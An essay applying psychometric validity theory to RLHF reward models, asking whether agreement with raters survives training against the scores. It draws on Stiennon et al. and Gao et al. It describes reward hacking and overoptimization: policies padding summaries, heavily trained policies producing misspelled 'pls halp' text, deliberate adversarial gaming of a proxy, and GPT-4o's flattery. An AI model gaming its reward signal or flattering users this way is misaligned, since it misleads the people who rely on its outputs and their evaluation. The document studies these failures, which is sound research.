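# Reward models under optimization: does evidence that the scores are valid survive training against them?

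## Reward models, validity and reactive measurement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's answer a single score, as a stand-in for a human reader's judgment. Developers train it on comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

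Developers usually check a reward model's scores against human judgment before using them to train a model, so the answers they check have not yet been optimized to score well. The result may not hold after training, and psychologists and educational researchers face a similar problem with tests. A test may measure people well when they have no stake in it but badly when they do, and sometimes being tested changes people or what they say.

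### One post through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one example post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date. He met the woman at a festival, they will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and excited. His own summary says he is terrified and describes a first date after three years in a relationship. A model trained only to imitate human summaries wrote that he is going on a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and is asking what to bring and do. It left out that he has never been on a date.

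Suppose a rater is asked to judge how faithfully each of these two summaries conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Neither is clearly right, since the model's summary (A) lacks detail and the man's own (B) is slightly misleading. Suppose the rater picks A.

The reward model reads the post together with one summary and puts out one number, $r$. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the summarising model, to which they added a final layer that produces the number. The scores of two summaries give a probability that a rater will choose A:

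$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released contains 64,832 comparisons.

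The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose to set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries. A score therefore condenses predictions about what raters would choose into one number, and it is connected to a summary's quality only through those predictions.

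In the training stage the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The quantity that the policy maximises also contains a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post and $y$ the summary. The fraction divides the summary's probability under the policy in training, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, by its probability under the model that training started from, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. If training has made a summary twenty times as probable, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the score by 0.3. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from its starting point, measured in nats.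 It is zero when the two models give every summary the same probability, and it rises as their probabilities diverge. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single way of writing and to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

The method worked. Raters preferred summaries from a trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size without feedback training, the figure was 43%. On the beach post, the larger trained policy's summary restored the detail about the first ever date and added the cycling and the nerves. It also ended with "Thanks!", which adds no information.

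The basic design is still in use. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) builds each reward model from a language model with a single-number output, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

### What makes a score valid

The standard American guide to such questions is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its 2014 edition defines a construct as the concept or characteristic a test is designed to measure, such as mathematics achievement or conscientiousness. For the Reddit summaries, the construct is faithfulness to the post. The same edition defines reliability as the consistency of scores across repeated testing, and validity as the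 degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use.

On this definition no test is valid in itself, and AERA, APA and NCME call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course, for example, does not show that the same scores can be used to judge their teachers fairly, so that use needs its own evidence.

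Reward scores have two uses. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that evaluation metrics and reward models both score outputs, but metrics are used to find a system's weaknesses and reward models are used to improve it directly. If the outputs are summaries, using the score as a metric assumes that raters would probably prefer a summary with a higher score, while using it as a reward requires the stronger assumption that pushing the score up will make the summaries better. Even excellent evidence for the first assumption may not establish the second.

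Much of the evidence in either case concerns a criterion, a separate outcome that the test scores should predict. For a hiring test, this might be later job performance. For a reward model, it is usually which of two new answers people choose. Psychologists often call this criterion validity, though the 2014 edition treats validity as a single concept supported by several kinds of evidence.

Stiennon and colleagues gathered a good deal of evidence on whether their reward models' scores were valid. Their larger model agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, a type of text it had never trained on, which was nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It did less well when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter.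 Human evaluators preferred the edited version in 76.4% of these cases, but the model scored it higher in only 62.6%.

The length bias also shows that a reliable score can be invalid. A finished reward model gives the same summary the same score every time, so it also repeats its errors. The inconsistency comes from people. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Disagreement of that size limits how well any score can predict one person's choice.

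### Measuring can change what is measured

All of this assumes that the thing being measured stays the same while it is measured. Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966), in *Unobtrusive Measures*, challenged that assumption in the social sciences, which they thought relied far too heavily on interviews and questionnaires. They wrote that such methods "create as well as measure attitudes", draw out untypical behaviour, and reach only people who are accessible and willing to cooperate. They recommended using traces that people leave without being asked. Araujo and Neijens (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures for media research*, give worn floors, worn book pages, litter and sales records as examples.

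This problem is called reactivity. A measurement is reactive when it changes the thing being measured or the responses it collects. For instance, a weigh-in at the start of a weight-loss trial may prompt people to diet before the treatment begins. French and Sutton's *Does measuring people change them?* (2011) draws on their 2010 review of health psychology, and its cases fall under three effects that are easy to confuse.

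Measuring an attribute can change it. In one experiment, women with breast cancer filled in a questionnaire about their illness and social support, with anxiety questions at either the beginning or the end. Those who answered the anxiety questions last scored higher on anxiety. French and Sutton think it most plausible that the other questions had made them more anxious, in which case the higher scores were accurate. A questionnaire about giving blood likewise appeared to increase the number of people who gave it, though the researchers had also sent reminders and thank-you letters.

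In other cases, the answers change without any change in the attribute. Completing a screening questionnaire on alcohol affected how much people reported drinking two to three months later, but self-reports cannot establish whether their actual drinking changed. Survey respondents who would have ticked "don't know" give an apparently meaningful opinion if the form lacks that option. Job applicants who fake a personality test deliberately give answers that don't match their personality.

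Measurement can also affect whose answers are collected. Postal questionnaires about diabetes had no discernible effect on anxiety, and French and Sutton say one possible reason is that the most distressed people could easily drop out. If so, the questionnaires did make some people more anxious, but those people's answers were missing from the results.

Researchers on medical trials have since made similar distinctions. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, the plan for a set of British guidelines, lists changes in behaviour, changes in reports of behaviour, and dropout. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021), which presents the guidelines, treats reactivity as established. It is still unclear when reactivity is strongest, and the average effect of merely asking a question seems to be small.

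Reactivity to measurement is greater when the stakes are higher. *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) groups changes in goals and incentives with the effects of being watched. It also includes Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law is a similar claim about social statistics used to make decisions.

### The policy as respondent

In RLHF, the policy takes the place of the human respondent. Scoring a finished summary changes neither the summary nor the policy, so a reward model used only for evaluation is about as unobtrusive as a measure can be. The same reward model becomes reactive when PPO uses its scores to update the policy's weights. Concealing the measurement, which helps with human subjects, would not help here, because the updates change the policy whether or not it has any information about the reward model. The textbook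 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly warns developers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model that trained it.

Training causes all three effects at once. It changes the respondent, which is intended here because the aim is a policy that summarises better, though a trial of a medical treatment would count such a change as contamination. It also changes the answers in ways that have little to do with that aim. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the model trained only by imitation. With length held equal, raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, so most of the gain was real. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores through longer outputs,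 while lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

Training against a reward model also changes which summaries get scored. Summaries that the starting model would hardly ever have written become normal, and the old ones disappear. This can make a measure less accurate even when nobody was optimizing it. ROUGE, an older automatic metric, scores a summary by its overlap in wording with a human-written one. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the models trained by imitation. On summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, although no one had trained those policies on ROUGE. The reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of these comparisons, so there were differences left to detect, even if good summaries are harder to rank than mediocre ones.

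All of this can happen without an intention to deceive. An applicant who fakes knows the honest answer and gives another, whereas PPO just shifts the policy toward summaries that score higher. If extra words raise the score, wordier summaries become more probable, even if the policy has no representation of a rater.

Agreement with raters before training guarantees little about agreement afterwards unless the policy has barely changed. Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 75% of pairs written by the starting model, and the same raters then judge pairs from the trained policy on the same posts. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the agreement rate can have shifted by at most the square root of the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows a change of ten percentage points, and from 1 nat upward the bound rules out nothing. Stiennon and colleagues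 trained one policy to a divergence of 250 nats. Where the bound rules out nothing, we have to rely on experiments, and theirs gave mixed results. Light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, while heavy training led to overoptimization, and the scores eventually ran against the raters' preferences. The question is what agreement before training tells us about the scores after it, when the policy has moved too far for any such guarantee.

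## What a validity argument for a reward score must show

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a method for questions of this kind in work published in 1992, 2006 and 2013. In his method, anyone who wants to use a score writes down each step of reasoning from the test-taker's answers to the decision based on them, then looks for evidence for and against each step. Kane first called this written reasoning an interpretive argument. By 2013 he called it an interpretation/use argument, because people usually want to act on a score as well as understand it.

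Every step has the same parts. Suppose a student gets 18 of 20 algebra questions right, and her teacher concludes that she knows algebra. The warrant is the general rule that permits this conclusion. Here, the rule is that students who get most such questions right know the subject. The warrant depends on assumptions that need evidence, for instance that the questions cover the whole course. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would cancel the warrant, such as the student having seen the questions beforehand. Kane treated the conclusion as a presumption, which stands until someone shows that a rebuttal applies.

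*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* divides a validity argument into four steps. Scoring turns an observation into a score, generalisation extends the score to performance across the test setting, extrapolation extends it to performance in the real world, and the implications step goes from there to a decision. For a reward model that scores summaries, scoring goes from raters' labels to a score, generalisation from a sample of summaries to all summaries, extrapolation from what raters prefer to real quality, and the implications step from a score to its use as a training target.

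The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a similar idea of compounding to automated pipelines for evaluating AI agents. The guide to Kane's method recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions, since more evidence for a step that nobody doubts adds little support for the conclusion.

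Recent work has brought this way of thinking to AI, mostly to benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers rank models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write its logic as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measurements on a set of models $F$, $A$ for the added assumptions, and $I$ for the inference that researchers want to draw. With a reward model, $M$ might be 75% agreement with raters on a set of test pairs, and $I$ the claim that training against the scores will produce better summaries. The work lies in spelling out $A$.

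### From label to score

A rater picks one summary over another, and the developer converts such choices into a number for each summary. The warrant for this step is that raters' choices express their judgment of the construct, faithfulness to the post, and that one number per summary can represent those choices. Much of the usual evidence concerns the raters. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's steps, lists as evidence how an assessor selects and trains raters and tests the wording and scoring options. The OpenAI team that built the Reddit summarisers checked how often raters agreed with the researchers.

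Giving each response a single score is also an assumption, and the Bradley–Terry formula makes it testable. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 point. The gap between A and C is then 2 points, so raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. But raters could prefer A to B for its detail, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, and then no three scores would match their preferences.

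Even when the numbers fit, a single score doesn't show how strength in one quality offsets weakness in another. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), raised this problem with Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but none covered the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Reward scores have the same problem, since a summary can lose a point for an invented detail and regain it for fluent prose. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) objects to a similar practice in tests of AI agents, where researchers have used different evaluators as interchangeable measures of "success". Handling the task, respecting the rules and deciding correctly whether to commit to an action are separate attributes, and one evaluator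 may track some of them much better than others.

Training doesn't change the old labels, but it makes the score's trade-offs between fluency and accuracy matter more. The starting model's fluent summaries may usually be accurate too, in which case the weight given to each quality hardly matters. But PPO can increase fluency without increasing accuracy. If small changes in wording improve fluency more easily than accuracy, a policy can raise its score while its summaries become less faithful.

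### From sampled answers to all answers

Developers test a reward model on some pairs of answers and draw a conclusion about pairs in general. Suppose it agrees with raters on 75% of 1,000 pairs it did not train on. The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 pairs it shrinks to less than one point.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify extending a test result to unseen cases. The test data must be independent of the model under test, the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. For a reward model, the cases are pairs of answers. All three conditions can hold before training against its scores begins.

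After PPO, the new answers are no longer independent of the reward model, because PPO made them probable by following its scores. They also come from a different distribution than the tested pairs. Only the number of cases is still adequate, so the small margin of error is misleading. Testing another 100,000 pairs from the starting model would shrink the margin, but it would still apply only to that model's answers.

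The rebuttal doesn't always defeat the validity argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that some dependence between test data and models merely widens the error bounds, so researchers need a larger sample to draw the same conclusion. This happens, for example, when a team keeps adjusting its models after seeing their scores on a fixed test set. In that case the population of cases stays the same and only the choice of model depends on the test, whereas PPO changes the population. The resulting error is also biased in one direction, because training favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones, and a larger sample of the old answers can't correct that bias.

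### From rater preference to real quality

Even if the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly on every possible summary, a developer would still need the warrant that the summaries raters prefer serve readers better. This warrant assumes that judging summaries for a researcher resembles reading them in ordinary life, and that raters notice the errors that matter. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the authenticity of the setting among the usual evidence for this step.

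*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory to language models that judge other models' text, which are closely related to reward models. It adopts several checks that Jacobs and Wallach set out for measures of fairness. A measure should cover all relevant aspects of the construct, correlate with other measures of it, predict outcomes related to it, and support hypotheses that researchers already have good reason to believe.

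For a predictive check of the Reddit summaries, researchers could give people only the summary, ask them five questions about the post, and see whether the summaries that raters preferred lead to more correct answers. For the beach post, one question would be whether the man had been on a date before. To check coverage, they would compare the raters' instructions with what a reader needs to know, including facts that a summary might leave out.

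Training can undermine this step without lowering the reward model's agreement with raters. Suppose raters spend a minute on each pair and favour confident wording when they cannot tell which summary is more accurate. This preference does little damage if the starting model rarely writes confidently without good reason. But optimization can make confident wording common, whether or not the summary is right. New labels from the same raters would still support the scores, while readers would do worse on the five questions.

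### From score to training target

The last step turns the score from a metric into a reward, and a small model shows how much more that assumes. Let a summary's score be its quality plus an error:

$$r = q + e$$

Suppose that $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance across the starting model's summaries. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Summaries that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point above average in quality, with error making up the other point. Selecting high-scoring summaries from the existing ones therefore raises average quality, but by half as much as it raises the average score.

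A policy in training can also write summaries that were rare or absent in that supply. If padding adds 1 point to the error and takes 0.2 from the quality, a padded summary scores 0.8 higher even though it is worse. Even if accurate, the correlation of 0.71 doesn't rule this out, because it describes summaries that the starting model wrote without any optimization for the score.

Educational tests have the same difficulty. A high correlation between algebra scores and later calculus grades would not show that weak students gain from a remedial course. To show that, someone has to compare similar students who did and did not take the course. Similarly, to test a reward model, someone has to train a policy against it and have people compare the policy's answers with those from before the training, as the OpenAI team did.

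That is much better evidence for the use than any agreement rate, but it comes only after training and covers only the amount of training done. The same team found that heavier training made summaries worse. Freiesleben and Zezulka end their version of Kane's procedure by narrowing the inference to fit the evidence and then checking it again. A developer following this procedure might claim only that light training against this reward model improves summaries of Reddit posts, and would need a new comparison before training further.

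### Whether consequences belong in validity

Testing specialists disagree about whether the effects of using a score bear on its validity. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made the most influential case that they do, in a 1989 chapter and again in 1995. He defined validity as requiring evidence for both the interpretations of scores and the actions people base on them, and he counted intended and unintended effects as part of that evidence. He didn't want a separate category called "consequential validity" because he thought effects help show what the scores mean.

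Messick considered harm from a test a measurement problem if it resulted from a flaw in the measurement, and a problem of social policy if it followed from an accurate measurement. He distinguished two such flaws: construct-irrelevant variance, where scores respond to something outside the construct, and construct underrepresentation, where the test misses part of it. A history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history. Scores can also be too high, if clues in the format of the questions let students find the right answers without knowing the subject.

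Reward models can cause harm in all of these ways. If the score rises with length, which is irrelevant, the policy may learn to pad. If invented details barely lower the score, it is missing something relevant, and the policy may learn to invent. Even if the scores track faithfulness well and training produces excellent summaries, Reddit users might read only the summaries and stop replying to the posts, so that people like the nervous 20-year-old get less advice. A more accurate reward model would not prevent that, and any remedy would have to come from deciding where to show the summaries.

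The classification depends on what the developer set out to measure. Messick admitted that people often dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs to the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers adopted as a goal. Flattery, as in the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, raises the same difficulty, because a score may be an accurate measure of users' immediate approval but a contaminated measure of helpfulness. Unless developers define the construct beforehand, they can call almost any harm a measurement flaw or a policy matter as it suits them. AI researchers are often vague about what they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for large language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured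 or none at all, and slightly under half had no reported justification or evidence that they measured it.

James Popham, an American testing specialist, argued in 1997 that people who use tests should care about consequences but should keep them out of the definition of validity. If a test correctly shows which pupils cannot do fractions, it remains correct when a school uses the results to humiliate them. Calling the test invalid would confuse a complaint about the test with a complaint about its use, and the school would look for a better test when it should change how it treats its pupils. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), likewise holds that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and for what people do with it, and that each needs its own methods.

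*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the test results. This definition excludes the consequences of using the test. A mercury thermometer, for example, is valid because heat expands the mercury, regardless of how anyone uses the reading. The definition also gives less weight to correlations between the attribute and other attributes than to research on how the attribute affects the score.

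Messick mainly replied that harmful effects are often evidence about what scores mean. An unexpected harm may be the first sign that a test misses something or measures something extra, and people who have ruled consequences out of validity may not look for it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, used Kane's approach to defend including consequences. If someone justifies a test by the good it will do, that claim needs evidence like the others in the argument. A post on the website of the National Council on Measurement in Education, *where my social justice warriors at* (2019), argues that leaving consequences out would be a disservice to examinees, who have the most at stake. But it reports only 16 studies since 1999 that had examined social consequences, so the principle had led to little research.

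Both camps in this dispute can count overoptimization of a reward model as a failure of validity. The consequences of a school test fall mainly on pupils and teachers, so Popham can separate them from the accuracy of the scores. The most immediate consequence of training against a reward model is a new set of answers, which the same reward model then scores. Popham's definition of validity covers whether it scores those answers accurately. Under the causal definition, the scores are also invalid to the extent that differences in padding cause the differences in score. The two camps would still disagree about the Reddit users who stop replying to posts, because the scores are accurate in that case.

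Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Kane's chain and the causal definition as complementary, since the definition concerns what validity is and the chain concerns how people can establish it. In the padding example, we can use the causal definition to ask which features of a summary affect the score, and then use Kane's chain to ask whether training will change those features without improving the summary.

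### What training does to the evidence

The claim that training invalidates a reward model could mean three things. Training might invalidate evidence that was good until then, in which case developers should collect it again afterwards. The evidence might never have covered training, in which case they should never have relied on it and should run training trials instead. Or the evidence might gradually weaken as the policy moves away from its starting point, in which case they can rely on it for a while, provided they limit the KL divergence and check the scores as the divergence grows.

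A finished reward model gives the old summaries the same scores after a policy is trained against it as before, so its agreement with the original labels can't change. In that literal sense, training can't destroy the evidence. But the raters' judgments could change. A developer might ask them to judge the old pairs again after months of reading the trained policy's summaries. If agreement fell from 75% to 65%, the old result would no longer hold for the people whose judgment the scores should predict.

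A more plausible version is that optimizing against a reward model does more damage than any equally large change in the answers would. To test this, a researcher could train one policy against the reward model and another against an unrelated scorer, stop both at the same KL divergence, and have raters judge pairs of answers from each. If the reward model's agreement with raters were much lower for the first policy, that would favour this version. Similar rates would suggest that unfamiliar answers were the main problem. The comparison would be imperfect, since two policies at the same KL divergence can produce very different kinds of summary. ROUGE's drop to chance-level agreement already shows that a measure's agreement with raters can fall without optimization against that measure.

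The *Standards* support the view that the evidence never covered training, because they call for separate evidence for each use of a score. Researchers could also test this view by building twenty reward models whose agreement with raters ranges from 60% to 80%, training a policy against each, and having people judge the results. If reward models with higher agreement did not produce better policies, even after light training, then agreement was never informative about how well a reward model would work for training.

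The same experiment would support gradual weakening if agreement before training predicted the policies' quality accurately after light training, less accurately after more, and hardly at all after heavy training. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* fits this reading because it treats construct validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. The bound from Pinsker's inequality also fits, within its short range. If agreement instead predicted quality accurately up to some amount of training and then suddenly stopped doing so, the result would be closer to destruction.

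The OpenAI results fit gradual weakening best, since the summaries improved before they got worse and the reward models kept some of their agreement with raters. But the results aren't conclusive, because they cover only a few reward models and don't show whether better agreement with raters before optimization would have led to a better outcome.

One can also accept two of the readings at once. Agreement on the starting model's summaries doesn't justify using a score for training without further assumptions, so to that extent the evidence never supported that use. Those assumptions may still be roughly true for small amounts of training and less true for larger ones. How much training is safe is then an empirical question, which the definition of validity cannot settle.

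The experiment with twenty reward models would be expensive. Collecting 1,000 human judgments for each model at each of five training stages would require 100,000 judgments, more than OpenAI's released dataset contains. Researchers can cut the cost by using a larger reward model in place of human raters.

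## Training against a simulated human rater

Before anyone replaced human raters with simulated ones, Stiennon and colleagues used real people to measure the effects of heavier training. They trained several policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A policy moved 3.8 nats from its starting point with a penalty weight of 0.10, and 19 nats with a weight of 0.05. Raters liked the summaries better after light training but less after heavy training, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

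For example, when the most heavily trained policy, at 250 nats, summarized a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who said he would like to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The policy's summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend repeat many of the same misspelled phrases, and several end with "pls halp". A reader can still tell roughly what each post was about.

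The pleas for help may come from a flaw that was already visible on ordinary summaries. The team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project scored the altered summaries higher about two-thirds of the time. This error would do little harm on ordinary summaries, because few of them end with a needless question.

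### A reward model in the raters' place

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model to reduce the number of human judgments needed. They called it the gold model and defined its score as the true quality of an answer in their experiment. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, served as imperfect stand-ins for the gold model, called proxies.

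The policies answered many kinds of written instructions. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained proxies on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, on a scale where the starting policy's average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

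They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change which answers come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting policy. An answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of all answers becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept answers gives

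$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.90, to a wrong answer describing a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers averaged over many.

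### Two curves with a peak

The averages follow two simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves more like an ordinary distance than the divergence itself. The gold score is then approximately

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at the start and $\beta$ how fast the improvement fades.

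The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 (6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 answers. It falls back to zero when $d$ is 5 (25 nats), which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n can therefore go past its peak, but sampling enough answers to lose all its gains is usually impractical.

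For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak is 1.79 when $d$ is 4.48, or 20 nats, and the score returns to zero at 148 nats. PPO can go that far, as the gymnastics summary at 250 nats shows. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, but it extrapolated worse.

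The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new scores well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. However, drawing 60 times as many answers raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extended only about 30% beyond the original range of $d$.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit proxies of every size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. On this fit, a small proxy gives much the same initial improvement as a large one, but its gains fade sooner. More training data also helped, though no proxy did much better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

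Reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ greatly in how far they move the policy. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement than best-of-n and also less overoptimization. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found something similar with real raters, who judged best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be about equally good, even though PPO had moved the policy further. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

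Gao and colleagues trained policies with various KL penalties and found no measurable benefit over ending training early. A heavier penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so the proxy overstated quality by more. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

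### Whether agreement beforehand predicts the outcome

These experiments also resemble the comparison of twenty reward models, because the proxies differed in how well they predicted the gold model's choices before optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on the test comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether a larger model or more data had produced that loss. They describe the gold scores at n = 1,000 as weak support for this.

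A more recent experiment found a case where the prediction fails. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that read two stories and write which is better, instead of scoring each one. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories. Smaller judges learned from its choices. A policy then wrote pairs of stories, a small judge picked one from each pair, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one.

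One judge with 4 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Training raised its agreement with the gold model on human-written stories from 60% to 83%. A policy trained against the improved judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by training step 460. A policy trained against the original judge was rated 542 at that step. A 300-point Elo lead normally means winning about 85% of the time. The improved judge still produced the higher peak, so its advantage depended on when policy training stopped.

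At every size, judges that answered without reasoning agreed with the gold model less often than judges that reasoned, yet they led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. This result is harder to interpret because the two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, and because the gold model itself answered without reasoning, which might have favoured judges that did the same. A small follow-up with a different model doing the rating was inconclusive.

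The two studies are compatible. Gao and colleagues' proxies were all built with one recipe and differed only in size and data, while Raychev and colleagues compared different recipes. Agreement before training may be a fair guide to which of several similar reward models will last longer, but it may be a poor guide when the models were built differently. The view that such evidence has no bearing on training therefore looks too strong.

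### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To explain the downturn, Gao and colleagues used a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. It divides the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional at basketball than in height. For reward models, the simplest case is a score equal to quality plus random noise. Optimizing that score selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score.

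In the extremal type, optimization reaches answers unlike those for which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learned to score length highly. Past some length, longer answers stop being better, but the score keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

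In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes more generally that changing the proxy may not change the goal. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, since both make the gold score rise less than the proxy score.

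Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent, which here would be the policy, deliberately games the proxy. The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

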